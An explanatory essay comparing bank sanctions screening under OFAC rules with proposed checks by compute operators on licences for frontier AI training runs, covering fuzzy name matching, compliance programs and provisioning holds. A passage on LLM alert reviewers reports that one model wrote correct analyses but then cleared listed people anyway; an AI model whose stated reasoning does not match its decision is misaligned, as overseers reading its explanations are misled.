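# Bank sanctions screening as a model for compute operators checking AI licences

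## What is a bank's sanctions check, and what would a compute operator be asked to check?

In sanctions screening, a bank compares its customers and payments with government lists of people and organisations it may not serve. Banks do most of this with software, every day, and regulators can penalise a bank that lets a listed party through. Since 2023, people who work on AI policy have proposed a similar check for companies that run large numbers of AI chips. Before a customer trains a very powerful model on those chips, the company would check that the customer has permission to do so, rather than checking for a reason to refuse, as a bank does.

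### Sanctions and the lists

Sanctions are restrictions that governments place on dealings with a foreign state, company or person, usually to change the target's behaviour or to keep money away from it. The United Nations Security Council adopts some sanctions, which member states carry out under their own laws. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom also impose their own sanctions and publish lists of targets, so an international bank checks several lists.

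The American lists matter well outside America. If a foreign bank sends money to another foreign bank by way of a US bank, and a party to the transfer is on the wrong list, the US bank must freeze the money, according to FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use. (FFIEC is the council of US bank regulators. The chapter is old and some of its figures have lapsed, but its basic steps agree with current Treasury guidance.)

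The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, runs and enforces US sanctions. It dates from December 1950, when President Truman blocked Chinese and North Korean assets after China entered the Korean War. It now administers dozens of programs, and its *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes several types of sanctions. Some programs forbid most dealings with a whole country or region. Some restrict one sector of a country's economy, such as defence or finance. Many name particular people and companies, which OFAC puts on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, the SDN List.

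The SDN List contains thousands of names, along with some ships and aircraft. OFAC lists parties for their conduct, such as drug trafficking, or their status, such as being an official of a certain government. Americans and American companies may not deal with listed parties and must freeze any listed party's property that comes into their possession. The rules also cover some parties that are not on the list. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, for instance, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not listed.

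These rules apply to other US companies as well as banks. OFAC states in one of its published answers that a US shipping company must hold a package in which a blocked person has an interest. A US company that rents out computers has the same general duty and must turn away a customer on the SDN List, whether or not anyone ever creates an AI licence.

The duty is also about results. OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy*, part of a set of answers for banks, points out that the law does not require them to use software or scan names. It requires them not to do business with a target and to block its property. Banks screen because they could hardly meet that requirement otherwise, and because OFAC can impose civil penalties on a firm that did not know it was breaking the rules.

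### A payment to a listed company

Suppose a pump dealer in Ohio tells its bank to send $80,000 to a shipping company abroad, not knowing that the company is on the SDN List. Before the money goes out, the bank's software compares the names in the payment order with the list and raises an alert. An employee then has to work out whether the payee is the listed company or another with a similar name. This can take a while, and OFAC tells banks not to complete the transaction until they have finished.

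If the match is real, FFIEC says the bank must execute the payment order and put the dealer's $80,000 into a blocked account, rather than refuse the payment and leave the money where it was. The dealer cannot cancel the order. The blocked account is separate and earns interest, and nobody can draw from it without OFAC's authorisation. The money stays there until OFAC takes the shipping company off the list, the government ends the sanctions program, or OFAC grants a licence to release the funds.

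The bank also reports the blocked funds to OFAC within 10 business days and again every year while it holds them, and it keeps its records for 10 years after the funds are unblocked. It may tell the dealer what has happened.

Freezing a payment like this is called blocking. Suppose instead that neither company is on any list and blocked persons own no part of either, but the dealer is paying for a shipment of pumps to Crimea, a region under broad US sanctions. The payment is still forbidden unless an exemption or licence applies, but there is nothing to freeze because no blocked person has an interest in the money. The bank therefore rejects the payment, which means it declines to process it and the money goes back to the sender, as National Law Review's *Blocking, Rejecting and Reporting* explains, quoting OFAC's guidance. As with blocking, the bank reports the rejection within 10 business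 days.

Some payments that look forbidden are lawful because OFAC has licensed them. A general licence covers a class of transactions, often humanitarian ones, and anyone who meets its conditions may rely on it without applying. A specific licence covers a named applicant and a particular transaction or series of transactions. According to FFIEC, when a customer claims to hold a specific licence, the bank should check that the payment fits the licence's terms and dates, and may want to keep a copy. This check is a small part of a bank's sanctions work, but it is the part closest to what a compute operator would do.

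### Sanctions screening is not money-laundering monitoring

Sanctions screening differs from banks' other well-known duty, watching for money laundering. In sanctions screening, the bank knows whom it is looking for, and the conduct hardly matters. An honest invoice for ordinary freight is forbidden if the company that issued it is on the SDN List, even if the invoice is for only $40, because OFAC sets no minimum amount. In money-laundering monitoring, the bank has no name to start from, so it looks for behaviour that does not make sense, such as a café depositing far more cash than it could take in selling coffee, and reports what it finds to the authorities. The legal bases also differ. US banks monitor for laundering under the Bank Secrecy Act, and FFIEC treats OFAC's rules as separate and distinct from that act's requirements for identifying customers.

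Both duties depend on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a bank identifies and verifies a customer and learns about its business, before and during service. The bank needs to know who the customer is to compare it with a sanctions list, and what the customer does to recognise an unusual deposit. KYC belongs primarily to the anti-money-laundering duty. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes it as a concept from finance under which banks vet customers and report suspicious transactions.

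The distinction matters for AI because "KYC for compute" can mean either turning away customers whom a government has named or noticing customers who are doing something worrying. Checking a licence is a third task, and it also needs KYC, because a licence is useless unless the operator knows that the customer is the party it names.

### Training runs, thresholds and licences

A developer makes an AI model by training it. Chips repeatedly run a very large body of data through the model and adjust its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Using the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. For licensing, a frontier training run is one that uses enough computation to cross a threshold regulators have set.

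The unit for such thresholds is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish this count from FLOPS, with a capital S, which means operations per second. They give 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster of chips as figures that regulatory proposals often use.

10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and a rough calculation shows why it takes so much hardware. Assume a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent of that capacity goes into useful work. Both are round numbers for illustration, and newer chips are faster.

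- One chip needs about 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.
- 1,000 chips need about 290 days.
- 10,000 chips need about 29 days.

A developer that wants a result within weeks needs thousands of chips, with fast connections between them because the chips exchange data throughout the run. Few developers own that much equipment, and many rent it.

The amount of computation is only a stand-in for danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer it as a trigger because regulators can count operations before a model exists, whereas a test of a finished model can miss a failure that nobody thought to test for. They accept that a fixed threshold catches less over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and they suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly. Unlike sanctions law, which has no minimum amount, a threshold also creates a reason to split one large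 job into several that each stay below the line.

An AI licence would authorise a named party to carry out a given frontier training run and be recognised under an international agreement. This is a proposal, and no such licence was in force in December 2026. Al Ramiah and colleagues include licensing in a plan for a worldwide system that could halt training above a threshold. One of them belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt, and they say they do not assume the political will exists. The nearest existing law is American and narrower. The Remote Access Rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement depends on where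 the customer has its headquarters, not on whether anyone has approved a particular training run.

An AI licence could be modelled on OFAC's specific licence, a written document that authorises a particular transaction, generally for a limited period. It would name the developer, the data centers, the largest amount of computation allowed, and the dates. The issuing authority would decide whether the planned model was safe enough to train. The operator would need to check only whether the licence was valid and covered the work.

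The idea of giving compute operators a bank's role dates from 2023. Microsoft's Brad Smith called for checks modelled on know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) worked out a US scheme, crediting Microsoft and other researchers. Governments ask private firms to enforce public rules because the firms already handle the transactions. A bank receives the payment order and an operator receives the order for chips, so either can stop the transaction before it starts, while an official might hear of it only afterwards.

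### A request for 50,000 chips

A compute operator is a company that runs AI chips in data centers and rents them out or uses them itself. Suppose the licence exists, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer asks an operator for 50,000 chips for 60 days without showing a licence.

The operator starts much as a bank would, by establishing who the developer is and who owns it, then comparing the names with the sanctions lists. It finds no match. A bank handling an ordinary payment would normally end its sanctions check there. OFAC publishes no "safe list" and doesn't certify that a person is not on its lists, so a customer can get no clearance beyond a search that finds nothing. The operator learns very little from the same result, because a developer that is not a forbidden customer may still lack permission for what it wants to do.

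Next comes some arithmetic. With the same assumptions as before, 50,000 chips pass 10^25 FLOP in just under six days, and in 60 days they perform about 10^26, ten times the threshold. (Their combined top speed is 5 × 10^19 FLOPS, only half of the 10^20 figure for clusters. A rule about speed would let this order through and a rule about total computation would catch it.)

The order is therefore big enough for a frontier training run, but the same chips could also serve an existing model to many users or run a few hundred small experiments, so the operator asks what they are for. If the developer says it plans to train one large new model, the operator asks for the licence and refuses the order if the developer does not produce one. This refusal is more like a rejected payment than a blocked one, because the operator holds nothing of the developer's to freeze, except perhaps a deposit. If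 the licence rules copied OFAC's, the operator would report the refusal within 10 business days.

If the developer had produced a licence, the operator would have had to check that it was genuine and then compare the order with its terms. OFAC provides an online status check for its specific licences and answers questions about a document's authenticity by case number. AI licences would need an equivalent that works across borders, because the operator and the issuing authority might be in different countries.

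The harder case is a developer that falsely says the chips are for inference. The pump dealer's bank had the shipping company's name in the payment order, but an order for 50,000 chips shows a quantity, a price and dates, and the operator has to rely on the customer to state the purpose. Allison and Triolo raised the same problem with an earlier US proposal for reports on large training runs by foreign customers. They wrote that cloud companies hold names and addresses and can see when a customer uses a lot of capacity, but would probably have to rely on customers for details of the training itself.

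## How does a bank screen a customer and a payment?

The pump dealer's bank stopped the $80,000 because its software connected a name in the payment order with a name on the SDN List. Several steps come before that connection, some of them as dull as loading a file on time, and a mistake in any of them can let the payment through. The Wolfsberg Group's *Sanctions Screening Guidance*, which dates from 2019, describes these steps from the banks' side. (The group consists of 13 large international banks, including HSBC, Citigroup and UBS.)

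Customer screening checks the bank's records of the people and companies it deals with against the sanctions lists, at the start of the relationship and at intervals afterwards. Payment screening checks the details of a payment against the lists before the money moves. The pump dealer could pass customer screening and still have a payment stopped, because that check would not have covered the shipping company, which was never the bank's customer.

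### The list and the customer file

When OFAC adds a name, each bank has to load it into its own filter. Some banks take the lists directly from governments. Others buy them from vendors, which merge several governments' lists, remove duplicates, and add foreign spellings or bank codes. A bank that relies on a vendor has to wait for the vendor's update, but OFAC's prohibition applies in the meantime.

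OFAC marks some aliases in its list files as weak, such as "Hassan the Old". Screening against these nicknames would set off a great many false alerts, and the Wolfsberg Group does not expect banks to do it.

The bank compares sanctions lists with what it knows about its customers. It screens each customer's name and the names of the customer's beneficial owners, whom it first has to identify. The Wolfsberg Group also suggests screening the bank's own employees, suppliers, landlords and the recipients of its corporate donations.

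The software cleans the text before comparing anything. Allen and Hatfield (2025), two Federal Reserve Board staff, describe one way to do this in their working paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* They put everything in lower case, removed punctuation and extra spaces, and spelled out common abbreviations, so that "ltd" became "limited". They needed 17 such substitutions for company names and 37 for addresses. They warn that cleaning can also introduce errors, because "St." usually means "street", but not in St. Mary's Lane.

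### What the filter reads in a payment

Banks usually send each other the details of a cross-border payment over SWIFT, a messaging network. In the traditional SWIFT format, field 50 holds the sender's name and address, field 59 holds the recipient's, and field 70 holds a free-text note about the payment. The Wolfsberg Group lists all three among the items banks commonly screen, along with the names and identifier codes of the banks involved. Newer messages, in the ISO 20022 format, use labels such as "debtor" and "creditor" instead of field numbers. When a bank finances trade, it may also check ships, ports, insurers and freight companies. Some of that information still arrives on paper, and an employee has to type it in.

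The filter can ignore amounts, dates and reference numbers, which the Wolfsberg Group considers irrelevant to screening. A compute operator would need to check quantities and dates, since they are most of the information it has.

Payment screening works badly for sanctions that forbid only certain dealings with a company, because the company's name in a message doesn't show whether the payment is lawful. The bank also needs to know in some detail what the payment is for, and the Wolfsberg Group accepts that screening may not be effective in these cases. An operator checking AI licences would have much the same problem, because a developer might hold a licence for one training run and not for the next.

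The bank has to screen the payment before it commits to moving the money. It may skip this check for a domestic payment if both banks follow the same sanctions law and have already screened their own customers.

### Matching two spellings

An exact comparison finds only names that are spelled identically. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, gives the example of the Arabic name Abd al-Rahman, which a Turkish bank might record as Abdurrahman. To catch such pairs, banks use approximate or "fuzzy" matching, which scores how similar two names are.

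A common measure is the Levenshtein distance. It counts the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. In lower case, without spaces or hyphens, the two spellings are:

- abdalrahman
- abdurrahman

Both spellings have 11 letters. Changing the fourth letter from a to u and the fifth from l to r turns the first spelling into the second, so the distance is 2. To get a score out of 100, you divide the distance by the length of the longer name, subtract the result from 1 and multiply by 100. Here that gives (1 − 2/11) × 100, or about 82.

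The bank then sets a threshold, and any pair that scores at or above it raises an alert. The table shows the same calculation for three more pairs. The company names come from Allen and Hatfield's test data.

| Listed name | Name in the bank's data | Same name? | Distance | Score | Alert at 70? | Alert at 80? | Alert at 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abd al-Rahman | Abdurrahman | Yes | 2 | 82 | Yes | Yes | No |
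| Abd al-Rahman | Abd al-Rahim | No | 3 | 73 | Yes | No | No |
| NPC International | NVC International | No | 1 | 94 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NPC International | N.P.C. Int'l | Yes | 9 | 44 | No | No | No |

With a threshold of 90, the bank misses Abdurrahman. At 80 it catches him, and at 70 it also gets an alert for every Abd al-Rahim, which is a different name. No threshold flags the right company without also flagging the wrong one, because the right one scores 44 and the wrong one 94. If the software first cleans the names by expanding "intl" to "international", the right company scores 100. But NVC International still scores 94, so somebody has to review it.

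Allen and Hatfield found the same trade-off across 2,756 comparisons. When they raised the threshold from 80 to 95, a larger share of the fuzzy methods' matches were correct, but the methods missed far more true matches.

Other measures miss different matches. Jaro-Winkler gives extra weight to agreement at the start of a name. Soundex, a phonetic method, reduces a name to a letter and three digits based on its consonants, so Smith and Smyth both become S530. But it gives the two spellings in the Turkish example different codes, A134 and A136, because it puts l and r in different groups.

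OFAC's free public search page uses two name-matching algorithms, Jaro-Winkler and Soundex, according to the agency's questions and answers, *Sanctions List Search Tool*. It compares whole names and then their separate parts, and shows the higher score. OFAC added another algorithm in January 2021 and advised users to repeat any tests they had run (*What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search*, 2021). OFAC doesn't recommend a score threshold, so each user must choose one.

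Compute operators might avoid much of this when they check licences, because an AI licence could carry a number that the operator looks up by exact match. Operators would still need fuzzy matching for their ordinary sanctions duty.

### From an alert to a decision

An alert only means that two pieces of text look alike. The reviewer first checks which list the hit came from. OFAC points out that it may be a list OFAC doesn't run, such as the FBI's Most Wanted. If it is a sanctions list, the reviewer compares the full entry, including aliases, birth dates and places, with what the bank knows about the customer or payee.

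Many of these reviews depend on a birth date and a judgement about a name. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, used a 291-word policy for first-level analysts, who review alerts before a more senior investigator does. Under this policy, an analyst may clear an alert only if the customer's birth date conflicts with every date in the list entry, or if the name really is a different name. A swapped day and month or a year that is off by one doesn't count as a conflict, and a different nationality isn't enough on its own. Any alert the analyst can't clear goes to the investigator.

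The reviewer records the reason for the decision, and some banks require a second person to approve it. If the alert is false, the bank releases the payment and may add the customer to a whitelist so that the same false match doesn't trigger another alert. If the match is real, the bank blocks or rejects the payment and reports it to OFAC.

A customer who passes the first check can later be added to a sanctions list, so the bank has to screen existing customers again. The Wolfsberg Group recommends doing so at regular intervals or when the list or the customer's details change, which can mean every day. The EU relies on daily customer checks for instant payments, which leave no time for human review. If a bank discovers that its filter has missed someone, it may also search payments it has already processed.

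### Ten real matches in a million payments

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, 10 of which involve listed parties, and its filter raises alerts on 1 percent of all payments, or 10,000. Even if the filter catches all 10 payments involving listed parties, only 1 alert in 1,000 is correct.

This can happen with a fairly good filter. It wrongly flagged 9,990 of 999,990 innocent payments, so it correctly cleared about 99 percent of them. But innocent payments outnumber the others by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. Assuming for illustration that a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, the bank pays for more than 800 hours of work to find 10 payments.

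Tests that include more listed people produce quite different rates. Huyut ran a fuzzy filter with a threshold of 85 on 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of whom were people on the UK or EU sanctions lists. The filter caught 1,117 of the 1,200 and also flagged 1,653 innocent customers, so roughly 40 percent of the customers it flagged were listed. In a real bank, far fewer than one customer in ten is on a sanctions list. Huyut also deliberately made many of the innocent customers namesakes of listed people, and he warns that his alert rates aren't representative of a bank's. He says that almost all the alerts banks see in practice are false positives, but neither he nor Allen and Hatfield measured the rate in a bank's live system.

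A compute operator would probably find screening easier than a bank does. Orders for tens of thousands of chips are rare enough that staff could read each one, and a false alert would take an hour of somebody's time on a contract worth millions. But the operator may also have a very large number of small customers, and if it had to look among them for pieces of one large job, it would have the same problem as a bank.

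### Filters that miss listed names

A false alert leaves a record, but when a filter misses a listed party, the bank may never find out. Supervisors and researchers therefore have to test filters with names they already know are on a list.

FI, Sweden's financial supervisor, tested the automated systems of 19 banks and published the results in 2024. None of the systems found every listed name in the test environment. In Huyut's test, the filter found every listed person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, but only 69 percent of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, and 90.5 percent of those with Turkish versions of names from the Cyrillic alphabet. Huyut then added a second method, which used an AI model to turn each name into a set of numbers and looked for names with similar numbers. This raised the two figures to 74 and 96 percent. People missed at this stage never reached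 a reviewer.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has assessed more than 150 firms since February 2022, according to its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (May 2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) notes that firms reported fewer suspected breaches between 2023 and 2025. This decline is hard to interpret, because firms may have committed fewer breaches or just noticed fewer.

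Some failures come from how a firm sets up and maintains its screening software, more than from the matching method. OFAC's 2019 framework for compliance programs lists faulty screening software among ten root causes of violations. Some firms had failed to load updates to the sanctions list. Others had left out the identifier codes of sanctioned banks, so a payment message that gave only the code could pass. Others had not accounted for spellings such as Habana, Kuba and Soudan, sometimes in places where those spellings are common.

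OFAC has also criticised the matching itself. *OFAC Lists FAQ 892*, a commentary on the agency's guidance, quotes OFAC's finding that the money-transfer company MoneyGram kept processing transactions for blocked persons in US federal prisons after it had begun to screen them. OFAC attributed this partly to "fuzzy logic failures". It also counted "weak algorithms" as an aggravating factor in the case of Payoneer, another payments company.

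### Amazon's settlement in 2020

Technology companies make the same mistakes. In July 2020 Amazon agreed to pay $134,523 to settle apparent violations of several US sanctions programs between November 2011 and October 2018. Amazon also rents out computing power on a large scale, but the violations mostly concerned cheap retail goods, worth about $269,000 altogether.

OFAC (2020) blamed Amazon's automated screening, which had failed to analyse all the relevant customer and order data. The software did not flag an address in "Yalta, Krimea", either for the city or for the unusual spelling of Crimea. It also let through orders for Iranian embassies in other countries. In several hundred cases it failed to flag correctly spelled names and addresses from the SDN List, so spelling variations don't explain every failure.

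One of OFAC's general licences allowed companies to wind down their business in Crimea until February 2015, on condition that they reported the transactions afterwards. Amazon reported 245 on time and another 362 much too late. The licence therefore no longer covered those 362, so transactions that had been lawful added to its apparent violations. An AI licence with a similar condition could stop applying in the same way, months after an operator had checked it and found it valid.

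The legal maximum penalty was more than $1 billion. Amazon paid far less because it had reported the problem itself and OFAC judged the case non-egregious, which set the base penalty at half the value of the transactions. Amazon also hired more compliance staff, built its own screening lists and improved its blocking of internet addresses in sanctioned places.

### Language models as reviewers

Since 2025 researchers have tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do some of this work. Allen and Hatfield asked eight models to score how similar pairs of company names or addresses were. On average, the four larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11 percent more of the true matches. If the same reduction in false positives held for the million payments above, about 800 false alerts would remain, and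 about 1 alert in 80 would be real.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would hold. Allen and Hatfield used another LLM to generate the difficult variants, and they left out personal names. Their ten countries were mostly English-speaking or western European, while the most common original languages on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. The larger models were also slow, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons that the fuzzy methods finished in about seven milliseconds. At the larger models' rate, checking one payment against 10,000 names one by one would take 75 minutes. Allen and Hatfield therefore suggest using an LLM only when the fuzzy-matching score is inconclusive, which nearly halved the running time in their test without losing accuracy.

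Huyut tested three LLMs that a bank can run on its own computers in place of the first-level analyst, and compared them with a simple rule that cleared an alert only if the birth dates conflicted. The rule sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to the second level. The models sent fewer, between 0.6 and 16.9, mainly because they could recognise that two similar surnames were different names.

But the models also cleared some people who were on the lists. Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass if its miss rate was no more than 2 percentage points higher than the rule's, allowing for statistical uncertainty. All three passed, but he then found that he had given 21 of the listed customers the wrong birth dates. The rule had been right to clear those customers under the policy, but they had been counted as misses. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody, the models missed between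 1.6 and 2.2 percent, and all three failed.

The models made different mistakes. One treated small differences in birth dates as conflicts, although the policy prohibited this. Huyut notes that *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a public test of matching on sanctions records, found that LLMs made the same mistake. Another model treated reordered or mistyped names as different names. The third usually produced a correct analysis but then cleared the person anyway, so a supervisor who read only its explanations would have missed the error.

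OpenSanctions, which maintains a database of sanctioned people and companies, describes a trial of two LLMs in *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026). One model judges whether two list entries are the same party, and the other looks for reasons to distrust the answer. If they disagree, a person decides. The trial only merges duplicate entries between lists, which is a safer job than clearing customers.

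Huyut would leave the dates to ordinary software, which can compare them without error, and let a model judge only the names. He would also have people check a sample of the alerts that the model clears. From July 2027, a new regulation will require banks in the EU to include "meaningful human intervention" in automated decisions to accept or refuse a customer.

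## What does OFAC expect of a compliance program, and what would each part mean in a data center?

People at the bank have to choose the filter's threshold, load new lists, read alerts and check now and then that everything still works. These people, their rules and their software make up the bank's sanctions compliance program. In May 2019 OFAC published a 12-page description of what a good program contains, *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments*. It addressed the Framework to every organisation under US jurisdiction and to foreign companies that do business with Americans or use American goods. The Framework doesn't mention data centers, so applying it to them takes some interpretation.

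### A program that the law doesn't require

OFAC's regulations require neither a formal compliance program nor screening software. A small exporter with no program and no forbidden customers has not violated them.

When OFAC investigates an apparent violation, it considers whether the company had a compliance program and how good it was, and may reduce the penalty if the program was effective. It may also consider the program when deciding whether a case is "egregious", which substantially affects the penalty. Karp, Gonzalez and colleagues (2019), lawyers at Paul, Weiss, thought this second use was new. They wrote that OFAC had previously looked almost entirely at the company's recklessness and knowledge, the harm it had done, and its individual characteristics.

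OFAC can also make a compliance program mandatory for a company by writing it into a settlement. Karp and colleagues counted 23 compliance commitments that OFAC had put into more than half a dozen settlements since December 2018. The companies had to certify every year for five years that they were keeping these commitments.

Some companies set up a compliance program only after they have violated sanctions. IMG Academy, a sports boarding school in Florida, agreed in 2026 to a $1.72 million settlement with OFAC. According to JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Update*, the school built a risk-based program after the violations came to light, and OFAC gave it credit. A company that rents out computers might also think of sanctions as mainly a problem for banks.

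### Changes since 2019

OFAC has not replaced the 2019 Framework. Its June 2026 introductory guide repeats the same five components and refers readers to the Framework for details.

Congress has, however, made a program compulsory for one industry. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers of payment stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a steady value) to maintain an effective sanctions compliance program. In April 2026 OFAC and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed rules to carry this out in *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). Subject to Inquiry's *OFAC Details Sanctions Compliance Expectations for the Stablecoin Industry* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that OFAC had never before dictated what a program must contain. The required elements closely follow the Framework.

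Under the proposal, OFAC could fine an issuer up to $100,000 for each day it lacked an effective program, even if no forbidden payment went through. It could add another $100,000 a day if the issuer knew or should have known of the failure. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) still listed these rules as proposed in November 2026.

A daily fine of this kind might suit AI licences better than the Framework does. OFAC generally weighs a company's program after an apparent violation, but once an unlicensed training run has finished, the model already exists. If the program were compulsory, a regulator could penalise an operator for lacking a licence check even if no unlicensed run had taken place.

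### Five components in a data center

The table gives OFAC's five components and one way a compute operator could meet each of them.

| Component | What OFAC asks for | What a compute operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | Senior managers approve the program, fund it, and give its staff authority and a direct line to them | Name a compliance officer who can stop a sale |
| Risk assessment | A regular review of customers, products, suppliers and locations | Rate customers by the size of the cluster they want and by their ownership |
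| Internal controls | Written procedures for finding, stopping, escalating, reporting and recording forbidden business | Put a hold in the software that assigns chips |
| Testing and auditing | Independent, objective checks and quick repair of any weakness | Have auditors place orders that the system ought to refuse |
| Training | Job-specific training at least once a year, with assessments | Train sales staff and the planners who reserve capacity |

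### An officer who can stop a sale

OFAC looks for a dedicated sanctions compliance officer, though that person may hold another post, such as export control officer. A compute operator that rents out advanced American chips probably already has somebody in charge of export controls, who could take on the licence checks too. OFAC also wants compliance staff who understand complex commercial activity as well as the regulations. In a data center, at least one of them would need to know how to work out what 50,000 chips can do in 60 days.

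OFAC asks senior managers to give these staff "sufficient authority and autonomy". It doesn't explicitly say that the officer must be able to stop a sale, but an officer who couldn't would be of little use. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the order for 50,000 chips over 60 days would be worth $144 million, and the people who negotiated it would push hard for approval. The operator could allow only the chief executive to overrule the officer, and only in writing, so that an auditor could later see who made the decision.

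The Framework also calls for a program that can oversee the whole organisation, including senior management. This matters most for an operator that trains its own models, because the head of its research division may outrank the compliance officer and want the same chips that customers want. If the operator followed OFAC's standard, the research division would have to submit its order and show its licence, as customers do.

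OFAC expects employees to be able to report misconduct to senior managers without fear of reprisal. In a data center, an engineer fixing an unrelated problem may well be the first person to suspect that a customer is training a model on chips it rented for inference.

### Rating customers by size and ownership

For its risk assessment, a company reviews where it might come into contact with forbidden parties. OFAC suggests giving each customer a risk rating at the start of the relationship, based on KYC information and the company's own research. The rating guides how closely the company checks that customer later.

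A compute operator could start with the size of the order, measured in chip-days (the number of chips multiplied by the number of days). The chip assumed earlier, running at 40 percent of its capacity, would take about 290,000 chip-days to reach 10^25 FLOP. A cautious operator would assume the customer could use full capacity, which lowers the figure to about 116,000 chip-days, and an order below that can't cross the threshold by itself.

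Three invented customers show why the operator would want to know more than the size:

- A university laboratory wants 64 chips for 30 days, or 1,920 chip-days. That is less than 2 percent of the cautious limit.
- An established medical software company wants 3,000 chips for a year to run a model that answers doctors' questions. That comes to 1,095,000 chip-days, more than nine times the limit.
- A company registered two months ago wants 4,000 chips for 28 days and won't say who owns it. That comes to 112,000 chip-days, and one more day would take it over the limit.

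The new company needs the closest attention, even though its order is just small enough to go through without a licence. The medical company looks the most worrying by size alone and should have to explain its order, but an operator can check that it has a product and doctors who use it.

OFAC also wants companies to assess risk when they buy another business, because acquisitions have caused many sanctions problems. An operator that buys a smaller data-center company takes over its customers and their contracts. The operator should review them before the deal closes, and its auditors should review them again afterwards.

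### A hold in the provisioning system

Screening is the most common internal control, according to the guide OFAC published in June 2026. For AI licences, the main control could be a hold in the operator's provisioning system, which is the software that assigns chips to customers and gives them access. It might work like this:

1. The system adds the chip-days in a new order to those the customer already has under contract and flags any total above 116,000.
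2. It assigns no new chips, and sales staff can't override it.
3. Compliance staff ask what the chips are for. If the customer plans a frontier training run, they check its licence with the authority that issued it.
4. If the licence isn't valid or doesn't cover the work, the officer refuses the order and reports the refusal.
5. The operator keeps the order, the customer's answers and the reason for the decision.

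In the stablecoin proposal, FinCEN and OFAC point out that OFAC has penalised companies for incomplete records and late reports as well as for forbidden transactions. They cite a $7.1 million penalty against a company called Gracetown in December 2025 for both sanctions violations and failures to report.

OFAC expects a company's controls to adapt quickly when the rules change. A bank has to keep up with new names on the sanctions list, and an operator would have to keep up with revoked licences and new thresholds. If regulators lowered the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, the cautious limit would fall to about 11,600 chip-days. The new company's order for 4,000 chips would then be almost ten times the limit, so it would not go through without questions.

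When a company finds a weakness, OFAC wants it to put a temporary safeguard in place until it can find and fix the cause. Suppose the hold works for orders that go through a salesperson but not for orders that customers place automatically. The operator could cap automatic orders at a few hundred chips while its engineers repair the system.

### Test orders

OFAC wants auditors who are independent of the work they check, answer to senior management, and have the skills and resources for the job. When Sweden's financial supervisor tested banks' filters, it used names that it knew were on the lists. An auditor at a compute operator could do something similar by ordering 10,000 chips for 30 days, well above the threshold, in several different ways:

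- with no licence
- with an expired licence
- with a genuine licence that names another developer
- as a small order first, followed by requests to extend it
- through the operator's own research division

The system should refuse all of these orders, so any approval reveals a fault. The auditor can cancel an approved order before the system assigns chips, so the test need not use any.

Testing whether staff could recognise a training run disguised as inference would cost much more. The auditor would have to run a realistic job, and at $2 per chip per hour, 10,000 chips cost $480,000 a day. An operator could run the test on a smaller cluster, but staff who spot a disguised job on 100 chips might not spot one on 10,000.

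The auditors may also be too close to the people they audit. FinCEN and OFAC accept that internal audits can be effective, but report that they sometimes lack the independence, expertise and resources to be thorough, and that external audits are often better. A compute operator might have trouble with either kind, because many of the people who understand a very large cluster also run it, and an outside auditor may need their help.

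An annual audit may not be enough. FinCEN and OFAC describe violations that happened because someone had configured compliance or testing software badly, switched it off or changed it over time, sometimes as part of a wider update. Engineers at a compute operator may change the provisioning system many times a year, and any change could disable the hold unnoticed. The operator could run its test orders automatically after each change, as banks can with test names.

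### Who needs training

OFAC recommends training all appropriate employees at least once a year, with an assessment and extra attention to people in high-risk jobs. At a compute operator, these would include sales staff, who have to know when to ask for a licence and which answers don't make sense. A customer that says it needs chips for inference but insists on putting all 50,000 on one fast network should have to explain why, because that arrangement is mainly useful for training one very large model.

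Capacity planners, who are easier to overlook, decide which chips to set aside for which customers, often months ahead, so they may hear of a large training run before anyone has signed a contract. They are also well placed to notice if three apparently unrelated customers ask for neighbouring clusters starting on the same date.

OFAC suggests that companies train customers, suppliers and business partners too, where appropriate. For an operator, this could be as simple as a page telling developers when they need a licence and how to apply. The page would save honest developers from having an order refused at the last moment, though it wouldn't stop dishonest ones.

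### The ten root causes

The Framework ends with a list of ten root causes of violations, which OFAC drew from its past cases. Four have close counterparts in a data center.

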